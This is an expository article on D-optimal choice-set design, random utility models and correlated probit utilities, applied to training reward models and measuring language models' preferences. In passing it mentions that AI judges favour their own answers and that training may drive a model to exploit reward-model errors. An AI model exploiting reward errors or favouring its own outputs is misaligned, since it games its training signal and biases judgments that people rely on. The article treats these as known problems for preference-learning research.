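# D-optimal choice sets with correlated utilities for training reward models and eliciting AI preferences

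## Background: learning preferences from choices

A choice experiment measures what a respondent values by asking them to pick from a few options at a time. The options shown together in one question, such as a pair or a triple, make up a choice set. Economists, marketers and health researchers run these experiments routinely. Because respondents tire and questions cost money, statisticians have developed rules for choosing which options to show together. One of these rules, D-optimal design, is to use the choice sets that should give the most precise estimates of the respondent's preferences.

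AI developers train language models partly on people's choices between candidate answers, and those choices are expensive to collect. Researchers who want to know what a language model itself prefers also ask it to make choices and fit a scale to its answers. The classical designs might reduce the number of questions needed in both cases. How much they would reduce it depends on the choice model they assume and on how well that model fits the respondent.

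Raters can score answers instead of choosing between them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgments, gives a typical scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). But scores have no fixed unit. One rater's 4 may be another's 3, and a rater in a generous mood will score everything higher. A choice between two answers needs no agreed unit, and it stays the same if the rater's mood lifts both answers equally. Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response for a rater to write, but raters can usually tell which of two attempts is better.

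In practice, scores and choices overlap. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary data. Some early projects had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer they preferred. Conversely, Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard econometrics text, treats a rating from 1 to 5 as a choice among five options.

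A drawback of choices is that they show only relative preference. The chosen answer in a pair may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The information a choice provides therefore depends on which options the designer presents together.

### The random utility model

People contradict themselves. A rater who sees the same two answers on Monday and on Thursday may pick differently, especially if the answers are close in quality. The random utility model builds this in. Each option $j$ has a utility, an unobserved value to the respondent, made up of a fixed mean $V_j$ and a random part $\varepsilon_j$:

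$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The respondent picks whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, derives the choice probabilities directly from this rule. Option $j$ wins when its lead in mean utility outweighs whatever advantage chance gives its rivals:

$$P(j) = \Pr\left[\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j < V_j - V_k \ \text{ for every other option } k\right]$$

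In most applications the mean is a weighted sum of attributes, the properties of an option that the designer can set, such as the price of a ticket or the length of an answer. The experiment is meant to estimate the weights.

McFadden notes that the same formulas can describe either one person whose utilities fluctuate or a crowd of people, each asked once, whose utilities are steady but differ from person to person. This matters later because a pool of human raters is more like the crowd, while a language model sampled repeatedly is more like the fluctuating individual.

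Utility has no natural zero or unit. The Stata tutorial *Flexible discrete choice modeling using a multinomial probit model, part 1* illustrates this with a choice among three health insurance plans. Adding a constant to all three utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which plan anyone picks. The analyst therefore has to fix a level and a scale by convention, usually by setting one mean utility to zero and fixing the size of the random part.

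What remains is to say how the random part is distributed. Two distributions have dominated.

The logit model uses independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which $\Pr[\varepsilon \le g] = \exp(-e^{-g})$. The choice probabilities then take a very simple form, which machine learning researchers know as the softmax:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a construction that shows why. It replaces each utility $U_j$ with $e^{-U_j}$, so the highest utility becomes the smallest value. With independent Gumbel noise, each $e^{-U_j}$ is distributed like an exponential waiting time with rate $e^{V_j}$. The probability that option $j$ has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax.

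With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability depends on nothing but the difference in means:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $V_1 - V_2$, often written $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$.

The probit model uses normal distributions. If the two utilities vary independently, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, their difference is also normal and its variance is the sum $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function,

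$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{V_1 - V_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

The probit model has no convenient formula for choice probabilities when there are three or more options. In 1976 McFadden thought it impractical for more than four, but statistical software now approximates the probabilities by simulation. The model's normal distribution allows utilities to be correlated, as they plausibly are when two options share an attribute. Under the logit model, utilities are uncorrelated, and adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two.

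### One pair in numbers

Suppose a rater compares two answers whose mean utilities are 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. Under the logit model, the rater chooses the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. Under an independent probit model in which each utility has variance 1, the standardized difference is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$ and the probability is 0.760.

Those two numbers are not really comparable, because the random parts have different variances. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a standard Gumbel variable as $\pi^2/6$, about 1.645. If the normal utilities have that same variance, the standard deviation of their difference rises to 1.814, the standardized difference falls to 0.551, and the better answer wins with probability 0.709. This is within about two percentage points of the logit figure, a gap that would take a lot of data to detect.

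The logit and probit models make different predictions when one answer is far better than the other. At a utility difference of 6, the logit predicts that the worse answer wins about once in 400 questions, while the probit with matched variance predicts about once in 2,100. An occasional wrong click by a careless rater on an easy question is therefore much less surprising under the logit.

Analysts reverse this calculation to estimate utilities from observed choice frequencies. If the first answer wins 76 times out of 100, the logit estimate of the utility difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15$. The unit-variance probit estimate is $\sqrt{2}$ times the normal score for 0.76, or 1.00. The two estimates express the same result on different utility scales.

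### From handwriting samples to reward models

The earliest of these models, the probit, comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to scale qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting, and assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next. His general law included a term for correlation between the two impressions in a pair, but he set it to zero in the simplified versions because the arithmetic was "almost prohibitive". He also saw that win rates of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable guides to the distance between two specimens, an early form of the design problem. Bradley and Terry published their model for pairs in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived the general logit formula from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, and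 a year later Block and Marschak showed that random utilities could produce it. McFadden made the theory a forecasting tool by tying utility to measured attributes. In Access Magazine he recounts predicting that the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system would carry 6.3% of work trips, when the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%, though McFadden concedes that this was partly luck, since his team had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. He shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. Language model developers later adopted Bradley and Terry's formula, and *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) explains that what they call the reward is the mean utility of a random utility model.

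### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model or select among its outputs. Reward models became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly as follows. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a respondent picks one. After many such choices, the developer fits a reward model that gives the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

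The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. It reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and represents them as a long list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. A small final layer turns that list into a single score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, and training means finding good weights $\eta$. (Developers usually adjust the rest of the network too.)

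Training minimizes a loss that comes straight from the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the respondent actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point lower. Each training step shifts the weights to lower the average loss. Liu and colleagues observe that when training changes only the final layer's weights, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight doesn't affect the loss, so no number of such comparisons can determine it.

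Labels run short partly because each one carries little information. A pairwise choice supplies at most one bit, while the feature vector of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model by now, has 4,096 entries. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and says serious data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Developers also can't simply stockpile labels, because the most useful comparisons involve answers from the model now in training or its close relatives. The firms that supply raters may need weeks of notice for specialist subjects such as mathematics.

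### Three kinds of respondent

Human raters are the original respondents, and for training purposes their choices are the thing the reward model is supposed to predict.

Language models can replace human labellers as judges. A developer shows a model the two answers, often along with some written principles, and asks which is better. Lambert puts the cost at under a cent per comparison, at least a hundred times cheaper than a human label. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. For example, language models tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. Better choice sets reduce the uncertainty that comes from noise, but if a judge systematically prefers its own style, they only make the estimate of that preference more precise. Reducing the number of labels also saves less money when each one costs a fraction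 of a cent.

Researchers also study the preferences of AI systems through the systems' own choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices using Thurstone's framework. In all 28 combinations of model and subject area, the fitted utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same approach to questions of educational theory. High held-out accuracy shows that a system's choices are consistent enough for a utility scale to summarize them, but not that the system acts on that scale elsewhere. The first study reports a gap between utilities and behaviour.

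Choices by human raters and AI judges help define a training target, whereas choices by the system under study measure that system and need not be used for training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes a similar distinction between economics, which infers preferences to understand the world, and reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to act in it. The two purposes require different kinds of accuracy. A reward model can be wrong about answers that the trained model will never write, but errors about answers it might write are dangerous because training may drive the model to exploit them. When the purpose is measurement, the utilities are the finding, so the experimenter needs to know how uncertain each one is.

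## How D-optimal design chooses comparisons

D-optimal design selects choice sets by estimating, before anyone answers, how much the answers will reduce uncertainty about the respondent's preferences. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single pair under the logit model.

### The information in one pair

Suppose an option's mean utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, with unknown weights $\beta$. Let $z$ be the list of differences between the two options' attributes, first minus second. The difference in mean utility is then $z^\top\beta$, and the respondent picks the first option with probability $p = \sigma(z^\top\beta)$. Write $y=1$ if that happens and $y=0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

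$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is $(y-p)z$, and differentiating again gives $-p(1-p)zz^\top$. This second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. A sharp peak leaves few plausible values for the weights, so statisticians reverse the sign and use the result as the pair's information matrix:

$$M = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The information doesn't depend on the answer $y$, so the designer can compute it before collecting any data. Under a probit model, a different factor replaces $p(1-p)$. Information from independent questions adds up. Given enough answers, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, whose diagonal entries are their variances. *Constructing Efficient Choice Experiments* (Rose and Bliemer, 2005) derives this for logit models with any number of options. Asking $N$ respondents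 the same questions multiplies the information by $N$ and divides every variance by $N$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to comparisons with uncertain outcomes. It is 0.25 when the options are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time and 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. The factor $zz^\top$ gives more weight to comparisons with large differences between the options, and doubling every difference quadruples this factor.

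The two factors conflict because a larger difference usually makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much a respondent dislikes long answers. The choice is nearly random if two answers differ only slightly in length, but easy to predict if one is fifty times longer. When length is the only attribute that differs, $z^2p(1-p)$ is greatest where the shorter answer wins about 92% of the time.

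With several attributes, the designer can make the differences between two answers large and still keep the outcome uncertain by having the attributes offset each other. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 2. An answer that is one unit better on both wins 98% of the time, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.018. If it is one unit more accurate but one unit less brief, each answer wins half the time and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. The second pair yields 14 times the information, although the attribute differences are equally large in both pairs.

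Asking only balanced questions, though, would not show how strong the preferences are. If the two options in every pair had equal utility, doubling all the weights would leave every choice probability at one half.

A single pair also gives information only in the direction of $z$. A reward model that learns only its final layer, with 4,096 features, therefore needs at least 4,096 pairs for comparisons alone to determine every weight.

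### Larger choice sets

For a set of any size, let $x_j$ be the attributes of option $j$ and $p_j$ its logit choice probability. The information is

$$M = \sum_{j<k} p_j\,p_k\,(x_j-x_k)(x_j-x_k)^\top$$

The information from a choice among a triple is therefore a weighted sum of the information from its three component pairs. Chai, Das and Manna (2019) show in *Characterization and Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments* that if the respondent is indifferent among $m$ options, every component pair has weight $1/m^2$. The weight is 1/4 in a pair and 1/9 in a triple, but the triple contains three pairs, for a total of 1/3. One triple thus provides about a third more information than one pair, but the respondent has to read 50% more. The total is 3/8 for four options and stays below 1/2 for any set size.

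Chai and colleagues also correct an older formula, which averages over choice sets when it should add them up. With the older formula, adding a question could appear to reduce how much we learn from the experiment.

### From a matrix to a single number

One design may measure the weight on price more precisely and another the weight on length, so the designer needs a single number to rank them.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix $M$. The weights that are plausible given the data form a region around the estimate, which is an ellipse for two weights and an ellipsoid for more. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so the D-optimal design minimizes this volume, as Bailey and Cameron explain in *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011).

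If there are $K$ weights, doubling the number of questions multiplies the determinant by $2^K$. Taking the $K$th root removes this exponent, so the efficiency of a design with information matrix $M$, compared with the best matrix $M^*$, is

$$\left(\frac{\det M}{\det M^*}\right)^{1/K}$$

A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many respondents for the same precision.

Other criteria summarize the matrix differently. A-optimality minimizes the average variance of the estimates. G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the model's predictions, and V-optimality minimizes the average variance of those predictions. G- and V-optimality suit an experimenter who mainly wants to predict choices, which *A comparison of criteria to design efficient choice experiments* (2006) describes as the usual aim of choice experiments.

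D-optimality has the practical advantage of ranking designs the same way regardless of units. Recording length in hundreds of words instead of single words multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant. Under A-optimality, the same change alters how much the variance for length contributes to the average variance, which can change which design is best.

### Three items at indifference

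The determinant is simple enough to work out by hand for three items without attributes, for example three answers that each have their own utility. Fix the third utility at zero, which leaves two to estimate, and assume the respondent is indifferent. Let $w_{12}$, $w_{13}$ and $w_{23}$ be the shares of the questions that go to each pair. Adding up the information gives

$$M = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} w_{12}+w_{13} & -w_{12}\\ -w_{12} & w_{12}+w_{23}\end{pmatrix}$$

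$$\det M = \frac{1}{16}\left(w_{12}w_{13}+w_{12}w_{23}+w_{13}w_{23}\right)$$

If each pair gets a third of the questions, the bracket equals 1/3, the highest value possible. If the designer instead uses a chain, comparing only item 1 with item 2 and item 2 with item 3, the bracket falls to 1/4. The chain's efficiency is $\sqrt{3/4}$, or 0.87, so it needs about 15% more questions than the equal split.

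That loss comes entirely from the missing comparison. With 200 questions split equally among all three pairs, each utility difference has a standard error of 0.20. With the chain, the standard error is also 0.20 for the two included pairs, but it is 0.28 for the difference between items 1 and 3, because the analyst has to infer that difference by adding the other two.

The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line for each compared pair. Each line's weight is the pair's share times $p(1-p)$. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the dots without forming a loop. Three dots have three possible spanning trees, and each product in the bracket multiplies the line weights in one of them. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) uses a theorem of Kirchhoff's to show that, for any number of items,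 the determinant is the sum of these products over all spanning trees.

Each tree is one way the comparisons can put all the items on a common scale. If the graph splits into two unconnected groups, no tree connects all the items, so the determinant is zero. The experimenter may then know the order within each group perfectly but not how the groups compare.

The same theorem covers choice sets of any size. The weight on the line between two items then comes from every set that contains both. Röttger and colleagues use this to shrink the search for a good design. With 20 items and sets of five, the original problem is to allocate questions among 15,504 possible sets, but their reformulation has only 190 unknowns, one for each pair of items.

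In practice, we can only ask each question a whole number of times. *Computing exact D-optimal designs by mixed integer second-order cone programming* (2013) notes that when the respondent is indifferent between all the items, the best design with a fixed number of pairs is the graph with the most spanning trees. The paper also solves cases with extra constraints, such as 15 comparisons among ten items in which one item must appear at least six times.

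### Where the criteria disagree

For many numbers of comparisons, the choice of optimality criterion hardly matters. For example, Bailey and Cameron compared designs that arrange eight items into twelve pairs, with each item in three pairs. The same two designs ranked first and second under both D- and A-optimality.

The criteria can rank designs differently when there are few questions. Connecting nine items takes at least eight pairs, and any design that does it with eight is a tree. All these trees tie under D-optimality, but the average variance of a utility difference is almost twice as high in a chain as in a star, where one reference item is compared with each of the others. This is because errors accumulate along the path between two items, which is at most two steps long in the star but eight steps long between the ends of the chain.

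With one more pair, the two criteria rank designs in nearly opposite orders. For nine items and nine pairs, the D-optimal design is a single loop through all nine items. The A-optimal design is a loop of four items, with each of the other five paired only with the same item in the loop. Bailey and Cameron recall that when computer searches first found such lopsided designs, some statisticians suspected a programming error.

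D- and G-optimality are more closely related. For any candidate pair, take the variance of the predicted choice probability and divide it by $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single answer. If $M$ is the information per question, this ratio is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$$

This scaled prediction variance always averages $K$, the number of parameters, over the questions in the design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a design is D-optimal exactly when no candidate pair has a scaled variance above $K$. The D-optimal design therefore also minimizes the largest scaled variance among the candidate pairs. Minimizing the largest unscaled variance can give a different design.

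Designers can also use the theorem to check a design quickly. In the three-item chain, the omitted pair scores 4, which exceeds $K = 2$, so the design should include that pair.

### Why the best design depends on the utilities

The three-item results all assumed indifference. In general, $p$ depends on the weights the experiment is supposed to estimate, so a design can be D-optimal only for particular values of those weights. Statisticians therefore call such a design locally optimal.

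Suppose three items have evenly spaced utilities. As the spacing grows, the result of comparing the top and bottom items becomes easier to predict, so asking about that pair adds less information. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which a chain, which compares only neighbouring items, is optimal. For three evenly spaced items, these conditions imply that the chain becomes the best design once neighbours are 1.06 apart, where the better neighbour wins 74% of the time. At a spacing of 2, dividing comparisons equally among the three pairs is only 77% efficient.

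Kahle and colleagues studied four items whose utilities were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 times a common scale factor. With the scale factor near zero, the best design spread the questions almost equally over all six pairs. The number of pairs used fell to five at a scale factor of about 1.4, four at 2.1 and three at 2.9. Beyond that point, the best design split the questions equally among three pairs that linked the items in a chain. As the scale factor grew without limit, an equal split over all six pairs came to need twice as many questions as the chain, because half of them went to pairs with a near-certain outcome.

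They also proved that any D-optimal design that uses the minimum number of pairs is a chain. With four or more items, a star design, which compares every answer with one fixed reference, is therefore never D-optimal, whatever the utilities. The star does have the best average precision among minimal designs when all utilities are equal.

### Designing without knowing the utilities

The simplest response is to assume indifference anyway. All the probabilities are then equal, and the problem becomes one that statisticians solved long ago for agricultural field trials. The resulting designs, which econometricians call utility-neutral, require no prior knowledge, and standard software can produce them.

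A second approach is to average over a prior distribution $\pi(\beta)$, which describes the values the weights might plausibly have. Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden (2024), in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*, choose the design that maximizes

$$\int \log\det M(\beta)\,\pi(\beta)\,d\beta$$

This integral has no closed form, so the computer has to approximate it for every design it considers. The usual search starts from a random design, changes one attribute of one option at a time, and keeps each change that improves the design. It often gets stuck at a design that no single change improves. Mao and colleagues instead used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design early on. Simulated annealing found better designs in the same computing time, particularly when the prior was vague. In *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial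 Logistic Models*, Bu, Majumdar and Yang (2019) replace the integral with a criterion that takes less computation. They average the information matrix over the prior, then maximize the determinant of the averaged matrix.

Choosing the prior requires care. Kessels, Jones and colleagues (2008) argue in *Recommendations on the Use of Bayesian Optimal Designs for Choice Experiments* that some priors in the literature are self-contradictory.

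The third approach is sequential. The experimenter asks some questions, estimates the weights, and uses the estimates to choose the next questions. If $M_n$ is the total information after $n$ answers, adding a pair multiplies its determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top M_n^{-1}z$$

The best next pair maximizes $p(1-p)\,z^\top M_n^{-1}z$. This value is high when the pair's outcome is uncertain and the data so far give only an imprecise estimate of its utility difference. The simplest version has two rounds, a small pilot and then the main experiment. Chance errors in the early answers can affect which questions are asked later, which can bias the estimates when the sample is small.

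### Gains and wrong priors in econometric studies

In the classic paper *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) used prior estimates of the attribute weights to rearrange the attribute levels in five existing designs, so that the options in each set had more similar utilities. This cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50%. The gains were smaller but still substantial when they deliberately assumed badly wrong weights.

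Ruseckaite, Goos and Fok (2014), in *Bayesian D-Optimal Choice Designs for Mixtures*, show how much a design's performance depends on the strength of the preferences. In their example, respondents compare seven pairs of sports drinks that differ in their mix of three sweeteners. They computed the best design for weights taken from an earlier tasting study, as well as a utility-neutral design. If the respondent is indifferent, it doesn't matter which sweetener takes which role in the utility-neutral design, but if the respondent has preferences, some arrangements do better than others. They also tried a design for a wrong prior, which exaggerated the importance of the first sweetener relative to the second and assumed fairly mild preferences overall.

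The efficiencies their paper reports for strong preferences seem too high. Their criterion is already the logarithm of a $K$th root, so a gap of 1.45 between two designs corresponds to an efficiency of $e^{-1.45}$, or 23%. The paper gives 81%, which comes from dividing the gap by seven first. The lower figure also fits their choice probabilities better: $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.21 in the tailored design, but 0.08 in the best utility-neutral arrangement and 0.04 in the worst. The table shows efficiencies recalculated from their criterion values, with the published figures in brackets.

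| Odds of choosing the best drink over the worst | Best utility-neutral arrangement | Worst utility-neutral arrangement | Design for the wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 to 1 | 23% (81%) | 6% (67%) | 17% (78%) |
| 6 to 1 | 98% (99.7%) | 92% (98.9%) | 96% (99.4%) |
| 3.8 to 1 | over 99% (99.98%) | 97% (99.5%) | 97% (99.6%) |

On either calculation, assuming indifference makes the design slightly worse when preferences are mild and much worse when they are strong. The last column separates two kinds of error in the prior. At odds of 6 to 1, the wrong prior had the correct strength of preference but the wrong relative importance of the sweeteners, and the loss was about 4%. At odds of 120,000 to 1, it also grossly underestimated the strength, and the resulting design did worse than the best utility-neutral arrangement. In this example, knowing roughly how predictable the choices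 would be mattered much more than knowing exactly which attributes drove them.

Averaging over a prior protects against some of this. In a second example, with cocktails of mango, blackcurrant and lemon, Ruseckaite and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights from a prior and evaluated each design on all of them. The Bayesian design beat the locally optimal one in only 58% of draws, but it rarely did very badly. On average, the locally optimal design would need about 9% more respondents to match it, and the utility-neutral designs 12 to 23% more. In the sports-drink example, making the prior vaguer also cut the average distance between the two drinks in a pair by more than half. A vague prior includes some very strong preferences, and under those, only similar drinks produce an uncertain choice.

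Kessels, Jones and colleagues (2011) similarly found in a case study that utility-neutral designs were "not competitive" with Bayesian designs for estimating preferences.

The efficiency calculations assume the logit model, so they measure what a design gains if respondents choose that way. They also compare optimized designs with each other, whereas experimenters often use less careful ones. Rose and Bliemer point out that many researchers generate one orthogonal design, in which attribute levels vary independently, without checking whether it is an efficient one. Röttger and colleagues found that the original designs of two real data sets were both less efficient than giving every possible choice set an equal share of the questions.

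## Correlated utilities and what pairs and triples reveal about them

Under the logit model, adding an option to a choice set never changes the odds between the others. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It keeps the logit model simple, but it fails when some options resemble each other.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose half of a city's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. Anyone who prefers driving to the red bus also prefers driving to the blue one, so the blue bus should take passengers only from the red bus. Half the commuters still drive, and a quarter ride each bus.

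The logit model instead predicts that each option gets a third of the commuters. Commuters split evenly between the car and the red bus, so those two options have equal mean utilities, and the blue bus has the same mean as the red one. The model therefore predicts that adding a bus that differs only in color makes a third of the drivers switch to a bus.

*Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007) gives a less extreme example with three restaurants in Berkeley. Chez Panisse and Lalime's are expensive and very good, while the Bongo Burger is neither. Chez Panisse has 10% of the market, Lalime's has 25%, and the Bongo Burger has 65%. If Lalime's closes, the logit model divides its customers in proportion to the other two shares, which leaves Chez Panisse with 13% and the Bongo Burger with 87%. Imbens and Wooldridge would expect shares closer to 35% and 65%, because people who like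 one expensive restaurant tend to like the other.

Similar options can make the Bradley-Terry model's predictions wrong in pairs too. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* includes an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a traveller is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, and also between Rome and Paris plus one dollar. The model then implies that the traveller is indifferent between Paris and Paris plus one dollar, when in fact everyone would take the dollar.

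Independent normal distributions don't solve the problem, because if three options' utilities are independent and have the same distribution, each option wins a third of the time by symmetry, whatever that distribution is. McFadden's example of two bicycles and a pony shows why a model also has to represent how similar the options are. Respondents split evenly on every pair, so a model that gives each option only a single score must give all three the same score. It then can't explain why the pony wins half the time when all three are on offer.

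### Utilities that vary together

The correlated probit model does this by letting the random parts of the utilities vary together. The utilities follow a joint normal distribution with means $V$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the individual utilities, and the other entries are the covariances between them. For a pair,

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{V_i-V_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij}$$

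Here $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. A strong positive correlation makes $s_{ij}$ small, so even a tiny difference in means determines the choice. This is why adding a dollar to one of two identical trips to Paris decides which one is chosen, while adding a dollar to the Paris trip barely affects the choice between Paris and Rome.

For the commuters, suppose all three means are equal, all variances are 1, the two buses have correlation $\rho$ and the car is independent of both. The share who drive is

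$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)$$

This is 33% when $\rho = 0$, 38% when $\rho = 0.5$, 43% when $\rho = 0.8$ and 50% when the buses' utilities coincide.

Utilities can be correlated because options share an attribute whose value to the respondent fluctuates. For example, a rater in a hurry marks down every long answer, so the utilities of long answers fall together. Utilities can also be correlated because raters differ. If some raters always like humour and others never do, the utilities of funny answers rise and fall together from one rater to the next. Both sources can produce the same covariance matrix.

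Asking raters the same question more than once can separate lasting tastes from passing moods. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes persistent disagreement between raters from cases where raters have no strict preference and would rather abstain or declare a tie. Suppose each anonymous rater makes one forced choice between two answers, and the group splits 50–50. Everyone may be indifferent and picking at random, or half the group may firmly prefer each answer. If the same raters see the pair again, indifferent raters will repeat their first choice half the time, while raters with firm preferences will always repeat it.

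Econometricians have two other common ways to avoid IIA. In the nested logit model, the analyst sorts similar options into groups and assumes IIA within each group. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the correlation within a group, which is roughly $1-\lambda$. With the two buses in one group, the share who drive is $1/(1+2^\lambda)$, which rises from a third to a half as $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0. The mixed logit model lets the attribute weights vary from person to person and averages the logit probabilities over that variation.

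Imbens and Wooldridge favour the mixed logit over the nested logit and the correlated probit. The nested logit requires the analyst to decide in advance which options are similar. The correlated probit doesn't, but it has many more parameters. After fixing the level and scale of utility, ten options have 9 means and 44 covariance parameters, and a hundred options have 99 and 4,949. Imbens and Wooldridge warn that samples of typical size are too small to estimate so many covariances precisely if respondents report only their first choice.

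### Why pairs cannot determine the covariances

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that even an unlimited number of pairwise choices can't determine the covariance matrix of a correlated probit model.

With three options, choices between pairs cannot determine all the model's parameters. Only differences in utility affect choices, so the model consists of two differences in means and three standard deviations $s_{12}$, $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$. One of these five numbers only sets the scale, which leaves four to estimate from three pairs, each supplying one probability.

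Even with more options, pair probabilities don't determine all the means and covariances. Each one determines the ratio $(V_i - V_j)/s_{ij}$, but not the numerator or denominator separately. If all the means differ, we can shift them slightly and adjust every $s_{ij}$ to keep the ratios the same. The adjusted values still correspond to a valid covariance matrix as long as the shift is small. With $n$ options, there are $n-2$ independent ways to shift the means besides changing their level or scale, so pairs leave at least $n-2$ parameters undetermined.

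The table gives an example with three answers. Every variance is 1, and the utilities of A and C are uncorrelated in both models.

| | Independent utilities | Correlated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utilities of A, B and C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| Correlation between A and B | 0 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between B and C | 0 | −0.44 |
| A beats B in a pair | 64% | 64% |
| B beats C in a pair | 64% | 64% |
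| A beats C in a pair | 76% | 76% |
| A is best of three | 55% | 50% |
| B is best of three | 30% | 31% |
| C is best of three | 15% | 19% |

A million pairwise choices would not help us decide between these models, but around 400 choices from the triple would, because the two predictions for A would then be about two standard errors apart. The models also have different means, so anyone who assumes independence when the second model is true will place B halfway between A and C, although B is closer to A.

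Pairs reveal least about the covariances when the means are equal, because each option then wins half of its comparisons whatever the covariances are, as with the car and the buses. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* notes that anything two options have in common cancels when the respondent compares them. One option can draw choices away from another only when at least three options appear together.

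### What a third option adds

A respondent can rank three options in six ways. The probabilities of the six rankings sum to one, so five of them are independent, one more than the four unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that these probabilities uniquely determine the means and covariances once the level and scale of utility are fixed.

Respondents don't have to give full rankings. If B beats A, then either B is the best of the three or C comes first and B second. Therefore

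$$P(C \succ B \succ A) = P(B \text{ beats } A) - P(B \text{ is best of three})$$

In the independent model above, this is 36% minus 30%, or 6%. Similar subtractions give the probabilities of the other five rankings, so a designer can get all six by combining best-of-three choices with pairwise ones. Best-of-three choices from a single triple aren't enough alone, because they supply only two independent numbers.

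The proof first uses the pair probabilities to recover each difference in mean utility as a multiple of the standard deviation of that utility difference. It then uses the rankings to recover the correlations between the utility differences. For example, A is best when A − B and A − C are both positive. With the pair probabilities held fixed, this happens more often as the correlation between the two differences increases, so the frequency with which A comes first determines the correlation.

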